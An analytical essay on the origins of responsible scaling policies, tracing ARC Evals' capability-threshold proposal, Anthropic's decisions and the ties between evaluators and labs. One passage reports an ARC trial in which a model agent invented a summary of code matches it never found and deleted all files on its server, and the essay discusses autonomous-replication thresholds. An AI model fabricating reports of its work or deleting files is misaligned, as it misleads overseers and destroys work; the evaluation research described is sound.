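The founders had also done as much as anyone to make AI more powerful. Amodei helped establish the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. These laws gave him a plan for progress but also a reason to worry. He told the journalist Billy Perrigo that the technology was "built from simple components" and that anyone with enough money could build it. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said the future founders all believed that models would keep getting better with more computing power, but that this alone would not give them the right values.

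Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and seven more of its staff soon followed them to Anthropic. Safety was one reason among several. According to a person who spoke with Amodei at the time, cited in Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei distrusted Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amodei would say only that his co-founders trusted one another and shared the same values. OpenAI had signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft before they left, and a later Fortune profile says the founders left partly over OpenAI's emphasis on commercial products. They might have left for these other reasons even if none of them had feared a catastrophe, so their departure is weaker evidence of such fears than it looks.

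Most of these accounts date from after ChatGPT, when founders had reasons to describe their past as far-sighted. Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast from March of that year, predates ChatGPT. Its listing introduces "a new AI safety and research company" and includes Anthropic's structure as a public benefit corporation among the topics. The board of such a corporation may legally balance investors' returns against a public mission, which for Anthropic is that transformative AI should help people and society flourish. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but the structure doesn't require them to do so at any particular point. Perrigo notes that it is unclear whether the public could sue if they didn't.

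#### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic disclosed in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. Perrigo dates the decision to that summer, just after training finished, when the company had roughly 50 people. In his account, Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune but feared it would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei repeated the story on a podcast in February 2026, and NDTV reported the same motive.

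Research and fear of a race are compatible explanations for Anthropic's decision to hold back, but fear of a race appears only in the later accounts. By then it was also a flattering way to explain why a competitor had got to market first. The decision is still the best evidence from before the surge that one of these founders would give up money for caution. Perrigo estimates that it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the company made it when hardly anyone outside the field was watching. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

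Still, Anthropic decided when to release Claude by looking at what rivals had already released, not by testing Claude against a threshold for dangerous capabilities. It said it began offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had shrunk. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, holding Claude back could do much less to prevent a race. The restraint may have failed to prevent one even before then. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot.

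### The objection from constant belief

Sorted by kind, the evidence contains a good deal of belief and principle and one commitment:

| Evidence | Kind | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's risk estimates, 2011 | Belief | What anyone should do about them |
| Hassabis's hope for a single team | Belief | How to keep rivals from forming |
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014–15 | Principle | What would make it stop a project |
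| Altman's email to Musk, 2015 | Belief | Whether the new lab would ever hold back |
| Founders' safety research, 2017 | Belief | When a system is too dangerous to train |
| OpenAI's stop-competing clause, 2018 | Commitment | Who judges the rival, and what happens if OpenAI leads |
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Principle | Which result would keep a model private |
| Anthropic's legal form, 2021 | Principle | When safety must outweigh profit |
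| Claude held back, 2022 | Belief, acted on once | Whether the next model would wait too |

For most of this period, people who feared AI asked who should build it. Hassabis wanted one team, Altman wanted a lab outside Google, and the Amodeis wanted a company that put safety first. The Charter's clause addressed the same question, since it would have handed the work to whichever careful project was closest to finishing. Someone could hold Legg's beliefs without ever thinking of a scaling policy, which bases a company's obligations on what a particular model can do, whoever the founders are.

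The main objection to the insider explanation is that insiders already held these beliefs in 2015, 2019 and 2021, and no scaling policy followed at the time. DeepMind adopted its first policy about thirteen years after the first dated sign of concern there, and OpenAI did so after more than eight years. Anthropic adopted its first about two and a half years after its founding. If long-held fear were enough to produce a policy, Google DeepMind should have adopted one first, but it was the last of the three.

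Founders' control over their companies fits that order better. Amodei ran the company he had co-founded, whereas Hassabis and Legg answered to Google. Mallaby describes tension between Hassabis and Google's chief executive as early as 2017. Founders who feared a catastrophe were plausibly more likely to act if they also controlled their company. But Anthropic's founders had been in charge since 2021, so control doesn't explain why they acted in 2023 either.

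If safety concerns caused the scaling policies, the best explanation for why the policies did not come earlier is that models were too weak to need them. A promise to stop when a model can guide a novice through making a weapon makes sense only once models are capable enough to raise that question. By Mallaby's description, GPT-2 could barely count to five in 2019. Legg had made a similar point in 2011, when he said he expected any abstract analysis of safety to be very shaky because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it. Anthropic's founders thought that many of their most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human level. On this view, insiders were worried all along and acted once models were good enough to test.

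The weakness of early models explains the lack of scaling policies well for the years up to about 2020. It would be unfair to doubt anyone's sincerity because they had set no bioweapons threshold in 2015. But a lab can make a conditional promise before the danger exists. In December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy took effect, Kaplan told the Senate that the systems then available posed no imminent concern. Anthropic had also left the policy's fourth safety level undefined and promised to define it later. It could have made a similar promise at its founding in 2021, with most of the levels blank. The explanation therefore has to be that models must be strong enough for people to design tests and to feel that the thresholds are near. That is plausible, but it is much harder to date when models reached that point.

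By the summer of 2022, the technology needed for a scaling policy probably existed. Anthropic had Claude, Beth Barnes was recruiting for ARC's tests, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August. Anthropic's policy came thirteen months later, and ChatGPT was released in between, in November 2022. The lack of technology can explain most of the delay before the policy, but not this last year, when stronger models and public alarm arrived almost together. A year is a short time for a small company to devise an unfamiliar kind of rule and get its board to approve it, so the lack of a policy by November 2022 is only weak evidence against the influence of safety researchers and founders. The case for their influence in that last year depends on whether anyone had already begun to turn their fears into thresholds and tests.

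## The origin of capability-threshold commitments at ARC Evals

By 9 September 2022, 82 days before ChatGPT came out, ARC's evaluation team had begun to turn fears about AI into thresholds and tests. That day, Barnes advertised for a researcher and a web developer, and explained that one of her aims for the team was to create metrics that labs could use in commitments. In her example, a lab whose model reached "capability threshold X" would promise not to "train a larger model until you've hit alignment threshold Y". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what the people responsible for it want.

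That rule is the core of a scaling policy, so the insider argument's second premise, that the idea came before the surge, is broadly true. Most of the detail came later, in 2023.

### The plan in the job advertisement

Barnes argued that once AI systems came close to threatening human survival, labs should follow procedures that kept them from building or releasing a dangerous one. That would take good measurements of both capabilities and alignment, and she thought the work could start on existing models. The team planned to:

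- test what current models could do, and predict how dangerous the next generation would be
- check its methods of prediction on older models, by forecasting each generation from the one before
- test labs' new models before release, as "a warm-up to stronger commitments in the future"
- design tests of alignment and deception for later models.

The plan for testing models before release is the most relevant to what caused the scaling policies. Barnes was already thinking about how to get labs to bind themselves, and the new researcher's duties included designing protocols for labs' decisions about scaling and deployment. Barnes also hoped the tests might produce alarming demonstrations, such as a model successfully phishing someone, in case people were underestimating the danger. So the team meant to raise some alarm itself, regardless of what the public was paying attention to.

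The advertisement includes a December 2022 note that points to a newer posting, so somebody edited it after ChatGPT's release. The sentence about thresholds was probably not added in that edit. A copy on a second forum, with slightly different hiring details, has the same sentence. Barnes also gave text-davinci-002 as her example of a cutting-edge model, and by early 2023 she was using its successor.

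Seven weeks before the advertisement, Barnes had described much the same tests in her call for contractors, without mentioning commitments. For $50 an hour, contractors would look for steps that a model had to take to gain power and that were very hard for current models. They would then try to show that a model could avoid the step, or could complete it with a better prompt, extra training or a helper program. Barnes was recruiting part-time testers and linked to a longer description of the project, so she had little reason to explain the whole strategy in the call, and its silence on commitments is weak evidence that the idea arose between July and September.

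### Earlier ideas about measurement and monitoring

Parts of the idea go back to at least 2021, when Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, called for research on measuring alignment in large language models. One sign of misalignment would be a model giving a wrong answer when a tester could show that it "knew" the right one. She expected clear metrics to encourage labs to compete on alignment. A poor score would have made a lab look worse than its rivals, but would not have prevented it from training its next model.

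Steinhardt came closer in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals that Barnes contributed to. He argued that measurement would make it possible to "hold models to certain safety standards" as well as to compare them. Such a standard becomes a commitment once somebody specifies what a lab must do when its model fails to meet it.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), published on 29 August 2022, considered how a company might make transformative AI safe, drawing heavily on Karnofsky's conversations with Christiano and others. A sequel, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022), imagined a company that could build world-changing AI within a year, and an organisation that tracked such projects and acted against dangerous ones. The organisation might be an international agency backed by a treaty, or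 a private nonprofit that companies voluntarily allowed to monitor them. ARC's evaluation team hoped to become something like that nonprofit.

But Karnofsky added in a footnote that he generally did not imagine the organisation following a formal scheme in which a verifiable event triggers a pre-specified action. He expected it to rely on expertise and a reputation for good advice. Two years later he used "if-then commitments" as his general name for scaling policies, but in autumn 2022 the conditional rule was in Barnes's writing rather than his, even though he was already advising her team. His footnote concerned an agency's powers over others, so he may have felt differently about promises a company makes about itself. Still, the footnote suggests that the if-then form came from ARC.

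### The evaluation plan in early 2023

Barnes explained the plan in more detail in early 2023, in a talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, but the plan was still recognisably the one from September.

She saw two main reasons a lab might build a catastrophically dangerous system without intending harm. It might wrongly think the system was safe, or it might know of the risk but expect somebody else to do something equally dangerous. A reliable test would address the first problem directly. It could also reduce the second if labs agreed on how each would respond to a given result, because each would then have less reason to fear the others. To design the tests, the team would work out how a model could cause a catastrophe, list the abilities it would need, and use them to set a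 threshold below which a model could not cause that particular catastrophe.

ARC tested models against a threshold of autonomous replication. Barnes chose it because many plausible routes to disaster over the next few generations of models included a stage in which a model gained resources, copied itself and became hard to shut down. She acknowledged that the threshold did not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was too limited to act by itself.

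The team wrote a small program that let a language model run code on a server, reason in writing, and hand tasks to new copies of itself. In one trial, they asked text-davinci-003, then among the most capable public models, to add a feature to that program. One copy of the model searched the code for the relevant lines and found nothing. It then made up a summary of matches and passed it back to the copy that had assigned the task. The model also tended to delete all the files on its server.

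Barnes doubted that extra training would be enough to make this model succeed. To estimate how far a model was from the threshold, testers could correct a few of its mistakes by hand and see whether it then finished the task or failed in several new ways. Such testing is slow and expensive, but Barnes thought that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford a few percent more for safety checks. She worried more about subjectivity, since a standard can't depend on whether the auditor likes the lab.

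Barnes said little about alignment, the Y of her 2022 rule, until she came to questions people often asked her. She explained that current models could be considered safe only because they were incapable of the dangerous tasks, not because they refused to try. She hoped that good tests and agreements would gain "something like a year" for alignment research once models were very capable.

### How one standard became many policies

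Barnes told Filan in 2024 that she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been working since late 2022, she thought, on what labs should commit to. At first they considered asking each lab for a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe, which someone would then review. Later they leaned towards a common standard requiring every lab to adopt specific safeguards after specific test results.

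The common standard was hard to write because the labs' circumstances differed so much. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive data such as Gmail's, while OpenAI would have had to build much of that from scratch. A rule fair to every lab needed many complicated exceptions, and a simpler one would have been far stricter than necessary. So ARC Evals decided to let each lab state its own red lines, and hoped that general pressure would tighten them over time.

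Kingdon expected advocates to revise their proposals on the way to adoption, and ARC Evals did. It still supplied the basic design, but it changed that design to account for what labs would find burdensome before any of them had published a policy. Letting each lab set its own thresholds also made it easier for a lab to set lenient ones.

Karnofsky joined the effort during this period. On 23 February 2023, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would first explore safety standards, which labs would enforce themselves at first and governments might enforce later. He reported "significant interest from some AI labs" and wanted to help ARC and others write standards that major labs were likely to sign. This was a month before the open letter calling for a pause, but nearly three months after ChatGPT, so it does not show that the labs would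 have been interested without the surge. The more than a year of preparation he mentioned was for handing over Open Philanthropy's leadership, so it is not evidence that he had been planning safety standards since 2021.

METR, then still ARC Evals, published a full description of the idea in September 2023, in the post that introduced Responsible Scaling Policies. The post credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design", and thanked Karnofsky and METR's own Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Other accounts from that autumn are consistent with these credits. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he had recently been refining the idea and advocating for it. The listing for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describes him as leading the push for labs to adopt such policies.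 Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he had spent much of the previous few months on the same effort.

Participants disagree slightly about when the idea began. Barnes's "late 2022" is a little later than her own job advertisement, and in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter recalled that METR formulated the request to companies in early 2023, with input from Christiano and others. They may be dating different things, since a sentence in a job advertisement is much less developed than a proposal that a company could sign. If they misremembered, vanity probably isn't the reason, because the later dates weaken their claim to have come first.

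### What the team added between 2022 and 2023

The five parts of an RSP make it possible to compare the two versions:

| Part | September 2022 | Added by September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A level of capability, with the focus on models gaining power | Misuse, with biological weapons as a worked example |
| Protections | A level of alignment | Information security, monitoring and restrictions on use |
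| Evaluation | Tests of current models and forecasts for the next ones | Procedures for catching warning signs promptly |
| Response | No larger model and no deployment | Careful handling of a dangerous model that already exists, and an exception for reckless rivals |
| Accountability | Nothing specific | Outside scrutiny and a careful process for changing the policy |

The change in protections probably did the most to make the idea usable. Nobody in 2022 could measure a model's alignment well enough to say when it had reached level Y, so a lab that accepted the original rule might have had to stop without knowing how to start again. A lab can, however, hire security engineers and restrict what users do. The team kept alignment as a requirement for later, when a model might be capable enough to escape, and allowed for an indefinite pause if a danger was so extreme that nobody knew how to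 contain it.

The new version was also easier to support. METR argued that RSPs should appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. Karnofsky similarly told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that people should be able to agree on measuring a risk whichever risk worried them most. This argument was especially useful in 2023, when there were many more people to persuade. The footnotes to METR's post cite a British minister and a California state senator who were already discussing responsible scaling.

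METR also wrote that it had designed RSPs as a first step for safety-concerned labs rather than "for policymakers". This supports the insider explanation, but the team revised the paragraph containing that sentence in October 2023 to answer its critics. Karnofsky's February announcement is better evidence because he was already describing self-regulation first and government later, before that criticism.

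### Karnofsky's later account of the goals

In February 2026 Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, recalled three goals behind the RSPs he had developed and pitched with METR in 2023. The first was to get companies to work hard on safeguards, since a company that had publicly tied a safeguard to a capability would want to have it ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to have companies try out practices that regulators could later require. The third was to help people reach a common understanding of which AI capabilities were dangerous and what to do about them.

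Karnofsky added that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it had never been a core goal. He had an interest in remembering it this way, since he was defending a new version of Anthropic's policy that removed much of its earlier commitment to pause. The 2023 post partly supports his account, since it allowed a developer to keep scaling, under strict conditions, if rivals would not stop. But Barnes had hoped to gain about a year, and under her 2022 rule a lab would have to stop training larger models. Karnofsky said he was reporting his own thinking and not METR's, and the two may well have wanted different things from the same policy.

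His account of the second goal bears more directly on causes. He hoped that voluntary policies would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it was weak. An advocate with that strategy had a reason to promote RSPs whether or not the public was alarmed. However, he gave this account three years later, and it concerns work he did during the surge.

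### From a forum to a company

An idea on a forum affects an AI company only if the company adopts it. The September advertisement alone doesn't show that any company did, so it is fair to object to giving it much weight. It is also weaker evidence than the imaginary October 2022 draft in the worked example, because a single conditional sentence could match a later policy by chance. People in many fields use thresholds, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on rules for biological laboratories.

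Testing for self-replication is a more unusual detail and is easier to trace. In July 2022, Barnes's contractors were checking whether models could make money and copy themselves. A year later, companies promised the White House that they would test for self-replication. ARC Evals' *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, a recruiting notice, gives the team's work as the reason people now take such tests for granted. Recruiting notices tend to promote the employer, so Anthropic's first scaling policy is better evidence. Under that policy, a model reaches ASL-3 if its overall success rate on a list of tasks related to autonomous replication is at least 50%. Anthropic developed these evaluations in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework they were developing.

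So the idea reached a company with some of its details intact. If one of the White House promises came from ARC's work, those promises are also weaker evidence of what companies would have offered without insiders.

Anthropic's acknowledgement also credits emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Barnes told Filan that there was "some amount of independent development" at Anthropic. If so, ARC Evals was less necessary to the outcome, but this doesn't weaken the insider explanation, because Anthropic's founders and staff were insiders too. The government proposals are harder to reconcile with that explanation, because they were part of the surge.

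Anthropic's policy took effect 375 days after Barnes's advertisement, and only the first 82 of those days came before ChatGPT's release. During those 82 days the team was testing models, hiring and planning to work with labs, but there is no public sign that any lab had agreed to a threshold. The separate red lines, the wider set of safeguards and the name all seem to date from after the release. Barnes attributed the change to red lines to differences in the labs' circumstances. Those differences would have caused the same difficulty without ChatGPT, if the labs had been willing to discuss commitments with ARC at all.

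## Personal and institutional ties between ARC Evals and the labs

The people behind ARC Evals already knew many of the people who ran the labs. Some had worked together at OpenAI, and one was married to Anthropic's president. These ties make the insider argument's third premise, that the idea had a way to reach the companies, easy to accept in Anthropic's case. It is harder to establish what they contributed to any decision. The ties also raise doubts about whether ARC Evals could judge the labs impartially.

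### People, money and offices

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he founded ARC in 2021. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay critical of Anthropic, places him in a small group of researchers whose work made OpenAI's releases possible. It also names Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, who all later co-founded Anthropic.

Beth Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She told Filan that she left OpenAI for ARC in the summer of 2022. She still owned OpenAI shares, which she could not yet sell, and made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of them. She sold them all in 2023. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement not to disparage the company and not to reveal that the agreement existed.

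Holden Karnofsky had the most ties. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. He and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and he and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while the couple were engaged. By September 2022 he was advising Barnes's team. The role was unpaid, according to METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, which also disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

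Two other ties were to Anthropic's governing bodies. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, Christiano was one of the five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually elect a majority of the board. The board that approved the policy had four members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

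The funders also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested in that round, and Schmidt Sciences, which he co-founded, now donates to METR. Before it collapsed, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried supported work on AI risk, invested $500 million in Anthropic. ARC Evals worked from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people in effective altruism and AI safety, and METR gave the same address when recruiting.

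People kept moving between these organisations after 2023. Christiano left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety, now works at METR. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, joined later and explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

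### Acquaintance, access and influence

A tie between two people can mean that they know each other, that one can put a proposal to the other, or that the proposal changed the other's decision. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose a building inspector plays tennis with a property developer. The club's membership list would prove acquaintance, and a diary entry about a conversation on fire exits would prove access. Proving influence would take something like two drafts of the developer's plans, with an extra exit in the second and a note saying that the inspector had asked for it.

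Sorted this way, most of the ties tell us less about the policies of 2023 than their number suggests:

| Tie | Period | What it shows about the 2023 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano works with Anthropic's future founders at OpenAI | Before 2021 | Acquaintance |
| Karnofsky sits on OpenAI's board | 2017–2021 | Acquaintance; his formal power had ended |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei | Older than Anthropic | Acquaintance, and very probably access |
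| ARC Evals tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 2022–2023 | Access |
| ARC Evals advises on Anthropic's tests | 2023 | Influence on part of the content |
| Muehlhauser sits on Anthropic's board | 2023 | A vote on the policy, with unknown effect |
| Christiano serves as a trustee of Anthropic | 2023–2024 | Access; no known say over the first version |
| Karnofsky works at Anthropic | From January 2025 | Nothing; he joined too late |

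The best evidence of access to the labs comes mostly from professional contacts rather than family or friendship. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that he had concentrated on private discussions, including encouraging companies to adopt such commitments. Barnes told Filan that her team had talked to several labs besides Anthropic, encouraged them to write policies and tried to help them manage the project from outside. She described this work as collecting feedback, finding out which requests would burden a lab most, and removing obstacles to proposals. METR has also mentioned its connections when recruiting, telling applicants that labs and governments could quickly put its findings to use.

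Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in print for helping with its tests of autonomous replication, and this is the only well-documented influence. Those tests are an important part of the policy, but the acknowledgment doesn't show that ARC Evals influenced the decision to have one. Muehlhauser was closer to that decision because he had a vote on the board, though the Amodeis held two of the other three seats. Nobody has published an account of the board's discussion, so he may have pressed for the policy or simply agreed with the founders.

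Karnofsky's job at Anthropic is the clearest case of influence, but over later versions of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he began advising the company extensively about a year after it adopted its first policy. He takes significant responsibility for the 2026 rewrite, having argued for the change for about a year and led the drafting. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that much of his work in 2025 related to the scaling policy and that he reported to Kaplan. This role is not evidence that he had similar influence in 2023, although his hiring suggests that Anthropic's leaders valued his views on the subject.

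His marriage to Anthropic's president is easy to overrate for a different reason. It let him reach her whenever he liked, but Anthropic's founders were already worried about catastrophe and could consult Christiano, their former colleague. If they would have listened to the proposal anyway, the marriage made no difference to the result. No public document shows what the couple said to each other about scaling policies.

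Outsiders can't easily find better evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with labs, policy work and funding, among other things. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees in August 2017 and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Decision-makers still consider these relationships before approving a grant.

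### Whether ARC Evals was a third party

ARC Evals was a separate organisation from the labs it examined, as people expect of a third-party evaluator. People also expect such an evaluator to see what it needs and publish what it finds, but ARC Evals had no right to do either.

Barnes has said that labs gave her team access when they chose to, usually under non-disclosure agreements, so the team had to ask permission before publishing anything it had learned. She said the team had always described its early work with labs as research collaboration, not auditing. She told Filan that "no one should consider us to be doing this kind of thing" until someone required labs to give evaluators proper access and let them report the results.

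She also played down the non-disparagement agreement she had signed with OpenAI. She had understood that it would not stop her from saying things that were plainly true, and had more or less forgotten about it. Anything she knew from inside the company or from testing its models was confidential anyway, so the agreement could matter only if she wanted to criticise OpenAI using public information. That is a fair point about its practical effect, but readers of ARC's assessment of GPT-4 in March 2023 could not have known that the head of the evaluation team had promised not to disparage the model's developer.

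METR bases its claim to independence mainly on its funding. It has not accepted payment from AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier rule that let lab employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies.

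Companies do give METR free use of their models, which it relies on for research as well as evaluations. Barnes conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and her colleagues could plausibly earn more at the labs they assess. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that criticising companies may hurt researchers who depend on them for access.

METR's access has improved since then. Its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), described a pilot in which METR assessed the risk of losing control of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had technical access to the models, reviewed non-public information about their capabilities and safeguards, and prepared a private report for each company. It still worked on terms that the companies had agreed to. But METR has shown that it will use its position to criticise, as it did in its public review of one of Anthropic's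 risk reports.

"Outside research partner" describes ARC Evals in 2022 and 2023 better than "third-party evaluator". It could tell a lab that a model looked dangerous, but it could not prevent the model's release or freely warn anyone else. On its old home page, ARC Evals said it was considering a much stronger role, certifying companies against its own voluntary safety standards, but was unsure whether it would go ahead. Its ties to the labs would have mattered far more in that role, since the same small team would have written the standards, advised companies on how to meet them and judged whether they had.

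ARC Evals appointed an outside body, the Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee, to monitor its work. The committee could advise ARC Evals on its riskiest activities and criticise it publicly, but could not overrule it. Its task was to prevent ARC's experiments and publications from causing harm, and its stated duties did not cover the team's closeness to the labs.

### The objection that one community oversaw itself

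Critics saw in these ties a single community that had founded a lab, funded it, tested its models, proposed the rules it should follow and joined the bodies that governed it. When Anthropic announced its trustees, some readers in the AI safety community complained that people close to Open Philanthropy had taken the powerful positions. Others had already warned Karnofsky that companies could shape self-regulation to look helpful while holding off government regulation.

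The objection could apply even if everyone is honest, because people who share friends, employers and assumptions may all overlook the same problem, and may find it awkward to propose a rule that would ruin a colleague's company. One commenter on *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky's 2023 essay on pausing AI, largely shared his view of the danger, and so wondered whether his conflicts of interest were part of why he favoured scaling policies over an immediate pause.

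Karnofsky answered the general charge in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* in 2024. He wrote that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he took care to tell the people he dealt with. He also argued that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of his family's shares, if it affected them at all. He did not expect this to reassure everyone. Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky after he joined Anthropic, said that the stake held by Karnofsky's wife made it impossible for others to see him as independent.

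His argument about the shares works if the alternative to a scaling policy is having no rules. Such a policy probably costs Anthropic money, so a husband who cared only about the shares would not have spent months promoting one. But a voluntary policy costs the company little compared with a pause imposed by law, because it lets the company continue until its tests find danger. His financial interest is therefore poor evidence that he was insincere, though it may have led him to prefer a scaling policy to a legal pause. He said his reason was that a conditional pause could win much wider agreement.

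The critics have a stronger case about process than about motive, because in 2023 no outsider chose the evaluators, set the thresholds or had a right to see the results. Their complaint, if correct, also strengthens the claim that insiders caused the policies, since a community can write the rules for its own oversight only if its members can get those rules adopted.

### One cause or two

The outside evaluators and Anthropic's founders had ties to each other, so they were not fully separate sources of the idea of scaling policies. Barnes's team proposed thresholds and the founders were receptive, though Barnes acknowledged some independent development at Anthropic. If two unconnected groups had arrived at scaling policies, that would suggest that almost any careful person would reach the idea once models became powerful enough. The idea would also have survived the loss of either group.

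Christiano and Anthropic's founders had worked on the same safety problems at the same company, and Karnofsky knew people in both groups. Even if Anthropic did its work independently of ARC's proposal, it may still have drawn on the ideas and friendships that led to that proposal. Their agreement is therefore less significant than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an evaluator and a founder each say from memory that insiders would have written a scaling policy without public pressure. Each statement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the statements are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, which takes a reader from even odds to 90 percent. Now suppose the two have discussed the matter for years. Once the evaluator has made the claim, the founder is 90 percent likely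 to agree if it is true and 75 percent likely if it is false. The founder's statement then contributes a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, which takes the reader from even odds to about 78 percent.

So evaluators and safety-minded founders should count as one cause when the question is whether insiders or the surge produced the policies, though they weren't interchangeable. Anthropic's founders feared a catastrophe and knew Christiano, so the company might well have written a policy with different tests even without ARC Evals. ARC Evals would have been far less likely to find a first company to adopt its proposal without those founders.

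Nearly all the personal ties to Anthropic are older than ChatGPT, so the surge did not create this channel. OpenAI and DeepMind were harder to reach through personal ties. By the end of 2022 the Amodeis, Christiano, Karnofsky and Barnes had all left OpenAI, and the company contacted ARC about GPT-4 through its general programme for outside testers. The only comparable tie to DeepMind was that Barnes had once worked there. The better connected a company was, the earlier it published its policy, but three cases are too few to show that the ties were the reason.

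## GPT-4's testing in 2022 and what the labs saw before the public

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, the company's staff, ARC and a few dozen other outsiders learned what the model could do before the public knew of it. The insider argument's fourth premise is that this kind of private knowledge, not public attention, gave insiders a reason to act in 2023.

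Testers might have found that a model could already do something gravely harmful, in which case it had crossed a danger threshold. Or they might have found that a model was still safe but much better at dangerous tasks than the one before, which would reveal a trend. If a riverside town should evacuate when the water reaches five metres, and the water rises from one metre on Monday to three on Wednesday, nobody has to leave yet, but a town with no evacuation plan should write one immediately. A scaling policy is a plan of this sort. The premise can therefore be true even if no model had crossed a threshold, as long as insiders could see that models were getting better at dangerous tasks.

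### What outside experts found in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them, describes the testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually had more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They tried to provoke harmful or mistaken answers, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and improve its other safeguards, then had experts test it again. The company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.

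The tests on weapons were the closest to what scaling policies later covered. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. It was most useful to people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use or contained mistakes that could have delayed or ruined an attempt to make a weapon. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong. The testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get.

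GPT-4's other dangerous skills were just as uneven. It could explain security flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. One tester connected it to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning syntheses and checking suppliers' catalogues. It used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a safe choice for a demonstration, but someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound.

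None of this comes near the threshold that Karnofsky later proposed, at which a model gives a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon. GPT-4 was somewhat more useful for research than a search engine, but it was unreliable. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI knew before ChatGPT came out. The system card gives dates for the start of recruitment and for a last round of internal testing, on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4's release, but not for the experts' individual findings.

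The choice of testers is better evidence for the insider explanation. OpenAI admitted that the way it found researchers probably favoured the risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It brought in ARC to test for autonomous replication, even though it described that risk as speculative. Hardly anyone outside the field was asking for such a test in 2022.

### ARC's test of autonomous replication

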